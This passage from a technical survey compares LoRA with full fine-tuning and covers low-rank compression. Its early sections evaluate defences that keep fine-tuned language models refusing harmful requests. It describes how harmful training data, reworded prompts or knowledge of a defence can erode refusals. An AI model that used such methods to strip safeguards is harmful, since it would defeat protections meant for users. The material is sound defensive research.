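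| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24.4% | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 83.8% |

AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA in average safety comes entirely from the last case. Over the other four, Safe LoRA averages 3.5% and AsFT 3.6%. AsFT's advantage in accuracy is more consistent. AsFT needs extra computation at every training step to calculate its penalty.

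### SaLoRA: keeping the adapter out of some output directions

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, look for safety in a model's activations instead of in the difference between two models. They trained simple classifiers on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to distinguish harmful requests with safe answers from ordinary exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of the same classifiers fell by more than ten percentage points in each layer, so fine-tuning had changed the features the classifiers relied on.

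SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful prompts and safe answers through the original model and records the layer's outputs, WX_h. It takes the 32 strongest directions of those outputs, which form the columns of U, and removes them from everything the adapter produces:

$$h = W'x + (I - UU^{\top})BAx$$

The adapter can then no longer write to those 32 directions, but it can still change the response to a harmful prompt through the thousands of others, so SaLoRA does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing.

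This restriction made training harder. To compensate, SaLoRA initialises the adapter from directions of W that matter to the new task and subtracts the adapter's initial value from W. Without this step, SaLoRA learned the task less well than ordinary LoRA.

The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe after one pass through Alpaca with rank-32 adapters.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
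|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 31.7 | 14.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 |

Adding a safety reminder to the prompt, a much simpler remedy, also helped. With the reminder, LoRA's rates were 9.4% and 5.8% on the two Llama-2 models, lower than Safe LoRA's. Adding the reminder to SaLoRA lowered its rate to 2.9% on Llama-2-7B and 1.4% on Llama-2-13B, and left it at 1.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

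In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on common-sense questions. At rank 32, SaLoRA averaged 62.3% accuracy with 1.4% of answers unsafe, compared with 60.5% and 5.8% for LoRA. Preparation and training together took about 5% longer than LoRA, and the saved adapter took up twice as much space.

Other teams could not reproduce these gains. In the CSULoRA experiments, which used only 64 safety examples to build U, attacks on models trained with SaLoRA still succeeded 41% and 55% of the time. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves SaLoRA out of its tables because SaLoRA did worse than every other baseline tested. Both teams included harmful examples in the training data, while SaLoRA's own tests used harmless data, so SaLoRA may protect refusals only against the milder damage done by harmless data.

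### Null-space protection

Zhang and colleagues restrict the adapter's inputs instead of its outputs. Their method, GuardSpace, records a layer's inputs X_h on harmful prompts and finds the directions that those inputs never use, known as their null space. These are the eigenvectors of X_hX_hᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. A projection P keeps only the part of an input that lies in these directions, so PX_h = 0. Placing P before the adapter gives

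$$(W + BAP)\,X_h = WX_h + BA\,(PX_h) = WX_h$$

Whatever values A and B take during training, the layer's output on these prompts stays the same.

The result extends to the whole model if every adapter has such a projection. The first adapted matrix receives the same inputs as before fine-tuning and produces the same outputs. Nothing else in the model has changed, so the next adapted matrix also receives its original inputs, and so on up to the last layer. The model's next-token probabilities are therefore the same as before.

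To see when this fails, suppose the only harmful input is (2, 0), so that P keeps just the second entry. With the adapter from the earlier examples,

$$BAP = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The adapter adds nothing to the output for (2, 0), and it can still learn from a harmless input such as (0, 3), where it adds (0.3, 1.2). But a new harmful prompt with the input (2, 1) changes the output by (0.1, 0.4). The adapter is guaranteed to add nothing only for prompts whose activations are combinations of those already recorded, and a rewording or a different system prompt can move a request's activations outside that set.

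The recorded prompts may also leave no null space. GuardSpace uses 520 prompts, which at only eight tokens each would provide 4,160 input vectors for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Usually no eigenvalue would then be exactly zero, and P would block the adapter completely. Treating very small eigenvalues as zero can avoid this, but then each layer's output changes slightly, and these changes can add up.

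If X_h comes only from the prompts, the guarantee covers only the first token of the answer, because later tokens also depend on the activations of tokens the model has already written, which P may not cover. Since the method preserves the original model's responses, it also preserves any harmful answers that model gave.

The second part of GuardSpace sets the adapter's starting weights. It computes the SVD of WX_hX_hᵀ, which resembles whitening but gives even more weight to strong input directions. It then initialises the adapter from the 128 smallest components, which contribute least to the response to harmful prompts.

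Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the harmful score for each proportion of harmful examples, and average accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 24.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 40.8% | 23.8% |
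| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 25.9% |

The original model's harmful score was 2.4%, so GuardSpace preserved its safety almost completely. Nearly all of this protection comes from the projection. With 10% harmful data, removing the projection raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%.

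The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because GuardSpace's adapters have rank 128 and the LoRA baseline has rank 8. The method also adds two decompositions per layer before training, one for the projection and one for the starting adapter. When a weight matrix is square, its projection matrix is the same size.

GuardSpace did about as well on two other models when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, lowering the harmful score from 30.0% to 3.2% on Qwen-2-7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B. But Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2% after GuardSpace, so a developer would have had no reason to fine-tune it. SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the training data, reached the same harmful score on Gemma with an accuracy of 76.2%.

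### How well the gains hold up

*Unseen harmful prompts.* SaLoRA's main test is fairly easy because it uses 30% of AdvBench, and the other 70% was used to build the safety module. GuardSpace has better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues built its projection from three different prompt collections and from a mixture of them, and each version was safer than AsFT on unseen harmful prompts. The number of prompts mattered more than their source. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and 4–6% with more than 220.

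Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA use no harmful prompts, so all their test prompts are unseen. However, most of these tests use direct requests. Someone who knows how a defence works could also design training data to get around it, a risk that Hsu and colleagues acknowledge for Safe LoRA.

Better training settings might prevent some of the damage that these methods repair. Hsu and colleagues left out results for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca because, at a suitable learning rate, ordinary LoRA raised the attack success rate by only about three percentage points. A higher learning rate weakened refusals but also made the model much less useful. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on AGNEWS without harmful data left the model's harmful score unchanged.

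A developer with clean data may therefore need only a sensible learning rate. The papers on these defences mostly compare methods at fixed settings, rather than choosing settings by task performance as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend. When the data contains harmful examples, ordinary LoRA does so much damage that adjusting the settings alone seems unlikely to prevent it.

Some of the competing defences also had poor settings. The Safe LoRA experiments gave SafeInstr only ten safety examples, even when the training data was Alpaca's 50,000 instructions. In SafeInstr's original experiments, adding 3% was enough to help, which would have been about 1,500 examples for Alpaca. The attack success rate with SafeInstr was 80% after training on Alpaca. But when Llama-3-8B was trained on summaries and 100 harmful examples, ten safety examples were enough for SafeInstr to do slightly better than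 Safe LoRA (8.5% against 10.3%).

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all need an unaligned base model to compute V, but some developers release only the chat version. Hsu and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Safe LoRA worked about as well with this substitute as with the base model. SaLoRA and GuardSpace don't need an unaligned model, but both need a few hundred harmful prompts, and SaLoRA also needs safe answers to them.

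## Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning: tests from 2024

With well-chosen settings, LoRA can match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized training sets, but it falls behind when the model must learn from billions of tokens. Published tests seem to disagree more than this difference in training data would explain, partly because they measure different things. An adapter can reach a low loss and still do badly at its task, and two models with the same task score can differ in how much they have forgotten.

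### Code and mathematics in Llama-2-7B

Hu and colleagues' 2021 experiments used narrow tasks. Biderman, Portes and colleagues set a harder test in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For continued pre-training, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction fine-tuning, they used questions with answers, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and made up to 16 passes through the data.

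They put adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 on every attention and MLP matrix and tuned the learning rate for each method. The table gives the best scores at rank 256. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
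| Code instructions | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on raw text, LoRA was clearly worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to reach its best code score, while full fine-tuning came close to that score after 4 billion. When trained on instructions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256, but the more usual ranks fell short on code. After four passes through the code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. Mathematics was easier, and rank 64 scored 62.4%.

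LoRA did better when trained on a broad mixture of conversations and other instructions, with even low ranks matching full fine-tuning on chat quality, exam questions and school mathematics. Biderman and colleagues suggest that code needs higher ranks because it differs more from most of the base model's training text.

After 250 million tokens of training on raw code, the weight changes from full fine-tuning already had a far higher rank than a typical LoRA adapter. Their rank grew with more training and was higher in the MLP than in attention. But Biderman and colleagues point out that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values, so the measured rank may be a poor guide to the rank the task needs.

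For example, suppose the useful part of a change to a 4096×4096 matrix is a single component with a singular value of 10, and training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry. The useful component is about eight times as strong as the strongest direction in the noise. But its squared singular value is only 100, while the squared singular values of the noise add up to about 1,680, so reaching 90% of the combined total takes roughly 2,000 components.

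### What the model forgets

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, where a higher score means less forgetting.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 61.7% (rank 256) | 54.5% |
| Code instructions | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Raw mathematical text | 61.6% (rank 256) | 61.3% |
| Mathematics instructions | 56.7% (rank 256) | 55.9% |

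A model that changes less will forget less, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well. On code instructions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's programming score and forgot less, but on mathematics instructions full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not reduce forgetting on code the way LoRA did.

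Later results are mixed. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the same accuracy (a forgetting score of 6.6 against 5.3, where lower is better), but in another it forgot much less (0.4 against 2.7). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of their earlier ability. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for that ability recovered about four percentage points.

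None of these forgetting scores measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether the two methods reach the same solution when they reach the same task score. They took the SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and compared the output directions. They call a direction $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original directions $x_i$:

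$$\max_i\,|\cos(y_j, x_i)| < \varepsilon$$

where ε is a chosen threshold.

For example, a 4×4 matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has output directions that each lie along one coordinate axis. Adding 2.5 to all 16 entries is a rank-1 change. The strongest component of the new matrix has a singular value of 12.6 and an output direction of about (0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.43). The largest cosine between this direction and any original one is 0.58, so it is an intruder at a threshold of 0.6. Adding only 0.1 to every entry creates no intruder, because each direction keeps a cosine of about 0.99 with its original.

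Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the ten strongest directions of every matrix. In Llama-2-7B, they found intruder dimensions with LoRA at ranks up to 256, but none at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA+, PiSSA and two other variants also produced intruder dimensions.

They also trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate. Full fine-tuning still forgot more, as measured by the model's loss on a sample of its original training text. Learning the new task less well therefore doesn't fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

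However, LoRA's advantage depends on the settings. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers changed the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

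$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^{\top}$$

Here σ, u and v are the intruder's singular value, output direction and input direction. Setting λ = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, setting λ = 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

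The comparison with original directions is a weak control, because those directions hold what the model knew before fine-tuning. A better control would shrink an equally large part of the LoRA update that is not an intruder. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) comes closer to this with interventions of equal size in different layers. It predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its prediction is within a factor of two of the correct value in 82% of layers. Layers above the predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without reducing task performance.

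Intruders seem to explain why some LoRA runs forget more than others, but they can't be the whole explanation for forgetting, since full fine-tuning has almost none and usually forgets more than LoRA. Counting them is also a rough measure, because *VeFA* found that a few intruders can carry much of a layer's update and many can carry little.

The comparison reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. When using LoRA to train one model on several tasks, it is probably better to keep the adapters separate.

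### Ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 for one pass through an instruction dataset and part of a reasoning dataset, and tuned the learning rate for every setting. They measured loss instead of task scores because loss is less noisy and follows regular trends.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed. In a model with a billion weights, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. The two methods' best learning rates differed by a factor of ten, as Biderman and colleagues had also found.

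In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Thinking Machines believes this is because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem matters mainly to people who use large batches to save time.

The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices, although both had about 250 million weights. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the MLP. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices, and their recommendation to do so no longer looks right for harder tasks.

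The two teams disagree about the scaling constant α. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, α = 512 gave much better programming scores than 32 or 256 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used α = 32 at every rank and could not improve on it. The teams used different models and data, and Thinking Machines measured loss rather than programming scores. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that α can have effects that task scores don't show. Adapters with α = 8 performed as well on the new task as adapters with α set to twice the rank, but they had more intruders and caused more forgetting.

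LoRA needs less computation per step than full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues found that it usually trained more slowly with standard software and a fixed batch size.

Smaller tests mostly support Thinking Machines' findings. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained models to write clinical notes and found that LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no clear difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in two image models when each run was repeated with three random seeds. Single runs had suggested that LoRA needed a large model to match full fine-tuning, a pattern that disappeared with the repeats. Even with three seeds, the uncertainty in the smaller model (±0.15 on a score of about 0.6) was wide enough that the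 test could have missed a large difference.

### Whether the data fits in the adapter

Thinking Machines explain their results by the adapter's capacity. They expect LoRA to match full fine-tuning as long as the adapter can store the information the model needs to learn from the training data. They cite earlier work finding that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that a typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers.

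*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured LoRA's storage directly and found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5. For the same number of weights, MLP adapters stored at least 1.5 times as much as attention adapters, which may be partly why MLP adapters learn better.

A rank-16 adapter on every matrix of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights, so at two bits per weight it can hold about 80 million bits. The table applies the same estimates to the Llama-2-7B experiments on code and mathematics.

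| Training data | Bits in the data | Rank | Bits the adapter can hold | LoRA score | Full fine-tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 20 billion | 256 | 1.3 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code instructions | 73 million | 16 | 80 million | 35.8% | 49.7% |
| Code instructions | 73 million | 64 | 320 million | 41.7% | 49.7% |
| Code instructions | 73 million | 256 | 1.3 billion | 49.8% | 49.7% |
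| Mathematics instructions | 103 million | 64 | 320 million | 62.4% | 64.2% |

Limited capacity explains the result for raw code well, since the data contains about 15 times as much information as the adapter can hold. It doesn't explain the rank-64 result on code instructions, where the adapter could hold four times the information in the dataset but still scored eight points below full fine-tuning. The estimate also overstates the capacity needed, because a model that learns general patterns doesn't need to memorise every token. Low rank must therefore limit learning in some other way, perhaps by slowing it down or by ruling out changes the task needs.

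### Reinforcement learning and the one-bit argument

Thinking Machines found that LoRA with a tuned learning rate, even at rank 1, reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set. LoRA also worked over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

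They had expected this because the marks contain so little information. In the methods they used, the gradient from one solution is

$$G = S \cdot A, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{solution})$$

where θ stands for the trained weights and A, called the advantage, is the solution's mark minus the average mark for that problem. S depends only on the text that the model wrote. Everything the gradient reveals about which answers are right must therefore come through the single number A. If the mark is simply right or wrong, and the model is right with probability p, one mark carries at most

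$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

This is 1 bit when p = 0.5, 0.47 bits when p = 0.9, and nothing when the model always succeeds or always fails. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1\ \text{bit} = 320{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 6 million bits, almost 20 times as many as the marks could supply. Supervised training on the same amount of text would supply about one bit per token, or thousands of bits for a long solution.

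Assuming one bit per solution is reasonable for right-or-wrong marks, but not for reinforcement learning in general. A mark on a 16-point scale can carry 4 bits, and feedback on every step of a solution can carry much more. Thinking Machines acknowledge that the figure may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which they used, with one reward at the end.

A bigger problem is that the number of bits needed to specify a change doesn't determine its rank. As with intrinsic dimension, a change that takes few bits to specify can still have full rank, and no rank-1 adapter could make it. The argument shows that a rank-1 adapter has enough storage, but the evidence that a good rank-1 change exists comes only from the experiments.

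The gradient also contains S, which depends on every token of the solution, so the adapter can pick up information unrelated to the marks. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that at equal accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training data as reinforcement learning did. Supervised training also stored most of a set of planted secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none. These differences are in the direction expected from the argument, but a factor of three is much smaller than the factor of about 1,000 per token that Thinking Machines estimate for the information available.

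### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer weights than a rank-1 adapter has. Their method, TinyLoRA, is a smaller version of LoRA-XS. It builds the small matrix R from fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only their coefficients:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

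Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each parameter count and averaged results over three random seeds. The results for reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests of varying difficulty were as follows.

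| Trained numbers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2% |

The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, while the marks in the GSM8K run could have carried up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four solutions each, three passes). The estimate of one bit per mark can therefore be hundreds of times larger than the model needs to store. Probably the model could already do most of the mathematics, and training only had to bring that ability out, for instance by making the model write longer solutions.

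Some of the improvement from 76% to 91% on GSM8K may come from learning the expected answer format. In the six-test comparison, the same untrained model scored 88.2%, and 13 trained numbers raised this only to 91.8%. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All of these tests involve mathematics, so they don't show that training so few numbers is enough to teach a model something new.

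### Replications and a failure at high rank

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 experiment and described it in the documentation for its TRL training library. On SmolLM3-3B, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning's average reward over 500 training steps, using a learning rate ten times as high. The reward measures success on the training problems, not on new ones. Earlier, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model that was competitive with fully trained models built on the same base. Training and evaluation cost $9. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA also matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when researchers trained LLaMA-7B on human preferences.

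Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found an exception using GRPO, a common method that compares each solution with the others for the same problem. LoRA worked at low ranks but failed abruptly as the rank rose, whereas a shortage of capacity would cause failure at low ranks. In the failed adapters, the changes were concentrated in relatively few directions. DoRA stayed stable over a wider range of settings and was competitive with full fine-tuning, although it had barely improved on LoRA in supervised tests with tuned learning rates.

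*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning concentrates an adapter's changes in a few components. Effective rank, which is high when many components have similar strength and low when a few dominate, fell throughout reinforcement learning at every learning rate tested. In supervised training at intermediate learning rates, results were better when effective rank rose. The paper attributes much of the difference to the reinforcement learning step that subtracts the average reward. Low rank may therefore suit reinforcement learning for reasons largely unrelated to saving storage.

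### Following a procedure

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to LoRA on small supervised datasets in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained Qwen models to follow customer-service procedures with several steps and branches, such as booking a trip. The travel dataset had only 1,912 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 each scored task success from 1 to 5 over 200 new conversations.

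| Judge | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |

The adapters usually finished the conversation, but often by skipping steps or leaving out information. LoRA also did worse on technical support and insurance claims. The gap was largest on insurance claims, the most complicated procedure, but it was much smaller on all three when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

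At rank 32, LoRA had a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89). Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a polite conversation have little to do with whether the agent takes the right branch. Thinking Machines measured loss in their supervised experiments, so their results don't rule out a difference of this kind.

Dennis and colleagues conclude that the task needs a high-rank change to the weights. The changes made by full fine-tuning had an average effective rank between 761 and 1,026, and their top 128 components held only 43–51% of the total squared size. The paper argues that no learning rate would therefore let LoRA match full fine-tuning. But these figures show only that a low-rank adapter cannot closely copy the particular change that full fine-tuning made. A different, low-rank change might work just as well, and noise alone can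 produce a high effective rank.

The training settings could explain much of the gap. The researchers used one learning rate for every rank and set α to twice the rank, so the factor α/r was always 2. The expected first update therefore grows in proportion to the rank, so it is eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16. This might be why the higher ranks did worse.

The adapters may also have trained for too long. The rank-32 adapter's loss on unseen conversations was lowest after three passes and then rose, but the paper lists 20 passes for the adapters and describes choosing the best checkpoint only for full fine-tuning. If the judges saw conversations from the final adapters, the low loss came from an earlier version of the model. Repeating the experiment with a tuned learning rate and the best checkpoint at each rank would settle whether procedures are an exception.

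## Choosing ranks and limiting accumulated error: what compression costs in capability

Whitening finds the best replacement of a given rank for one matrix, judged by that matrix's output on the calibration text. LLaMA-7B has 224 matrices to compress, seven in each of its 32 layers, so a compression method also has to divide the rank among them and limit the errors that pass from one layer to the next. Methods from 2025 and 2026 do both much better than SVD-LLM did. But removing a fifth of the parameters still greatly reduces the model's ability, often more when it has to write out a solution than when it only picks an answer.

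### Why equal ranks waste capacity

SVD-LLM gives matrices of the same size the same rank. Suppose two equal-sized matrices have whitened singular values (10, 6, 5) and (4, 1, 1), and we can keep four components in total. Keeping two from each matrix discards the 5 and a 1, for a squared output error of 26, while keeping the four largest overall discards the two 1s, for an error of 2.

When Abbasi and colleagues ranked all the components in LLaMA-7B by singular value and discarded the smallest, removing 40% of the parameters, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 32,750, compared with 13.1 when every matrix had the same rank. The likely reason is that each singular value measures error only in its own matrix's output, and an error of the same size may do much more harm in some layers than in others. Discarding the smallest values can therefore minimise the total error but leave it in the layers where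 it does more harm.

Their own method, Zero Sum SVD, instead estimates how much the removal of each component would change the model's loss on the calibration text:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\sigma_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the singular value grows. The method removes components from each matrix in order, smallest first, so each matrix has one candidate at a time. When possible, it picks a candidate predicted to raise the loss if the running total of predicted changes is zero or below, and one predicted to lower the loss if the total is positive. If several qualify, it removes the one with the smallest predicted effect.

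To see how this differs from ranking by singular value, give the two matrices some made-up sensitivities:

| Component | Singular value | $g_i$ | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix, smallest | 5 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| First matrix, next | 6 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Second matrix, smallest | 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Second matrix, next | 1 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

The method removes the 5 first because its predicted increase in loss, +0.10, is the smaller of the two. The total is now positive, so the method removes the 6 next, which brings the total to −0.02. These two removals give a squared output error of 61. Removing the two 1s instead would have given a squared output error of only 2, but a predicted rise in loss of 0.90.

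The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 under each rule.

| Rule for removing components | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranks (SVD-LLM) | 13.1 | 53.7 |
| Smallest singular value first | 32,750 | 803,599 |
| Largest predicted fall in loss first | 369,350 | 182,452 |
| Smallest predicted effect first | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Zero-sum | 11.4 | 45.2 |

At 40% compression, most of the improvement over equal ranks comes from estimating the effect on the loss. At 60%, most of it comes from balancing predicted increases in the loss against predicted decreases. The third rule removes the components whose removal is predicted to improve the model, but this destroys the model because the predictions hold only for small changes, and removing thousands of components is a large one. For the same reason, the loss can rise even when the predicted total change is near zero. At 40%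 compression, perplexity still doubles from 5.68.

Compared with equal ranks, Zero Sum SVD keeps less of the query and key matrices and more of the MLP.

Other methods score whole layers. One common score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, so a layer that changes its input more gets more rank. Odema and colleagues point out that compression changes these scores. Removing 15% of Llama-3.2-1B's parameters raised one layer's score from 0.49 to 0.54 and lowered another's from 0.13 to 0.10. They therefore compress the model, measure the scores again and repeat. This usually improves accuracy by well under one percentage point.

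A search can choose ranks without such scores. *GA-SVD* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a workable allocation and repeatedly moves some rank from one randomly chosen matrix to another. In each of 100 rounds, it tests 16 altered versions and keeps the one whose next-token probabilities are closest to the original model's. The whole procedure took 5.2 hours for Mistral-7B, against 112.4 hours for Dobi-SVD, which learns its ranks by gradient descent. Abbasi and colleagues, using LLaMA-7B and different hardware, timed Dobi-SVD at 19.25 hours and SVD-LLM at 7.9 minutes.

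### Errors that pass from layer to layer

SVD-LLM compresses each matrix to suit the inputs it received in the original model, but compressing the earlier layers changes those inputs. In *SAES-SVD*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in a Llama model compressed with SVD-LLM, the cosine similarity between the compressed and original outputs fell from 0.97 in the early layers to 0.79 in the late ones. Odema and colleagues found the same pattern with another method. In Llama-3.2-3B, the squared error in the activations rose from about 1% of their squared size at layer 5 to 27% at the last layer.

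Let X be a layer's original inputs and X' the inputs it receives after the earlier layers have been compressed. Suppose this compression has weakened the signal, so that X' = 0.9X. A matrix fitted to the original inputs stays at W and outputs 0.9WX. If every layer weakened the signal equally, 35% of it would be left after ten layers. Fitting the matrix to reproduce W's output on X' doesn't help, because that target is also 0.9WX. To correct the error, the compressed matrix has to produce the original output WX from X', which here means W' = W/0.9.

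AA-SVD, the method of Sinha and Fleuret, includes this "anchored" objective and solves it exactly:

$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(W')\le r}\|WX - W'X'\|_F^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W' = \left(WXX'^{\top}(X'X'^{\top})^{-1}S\right)_r S^{-1}, \qquad SS^{\top} = X'X'^{\top}$$

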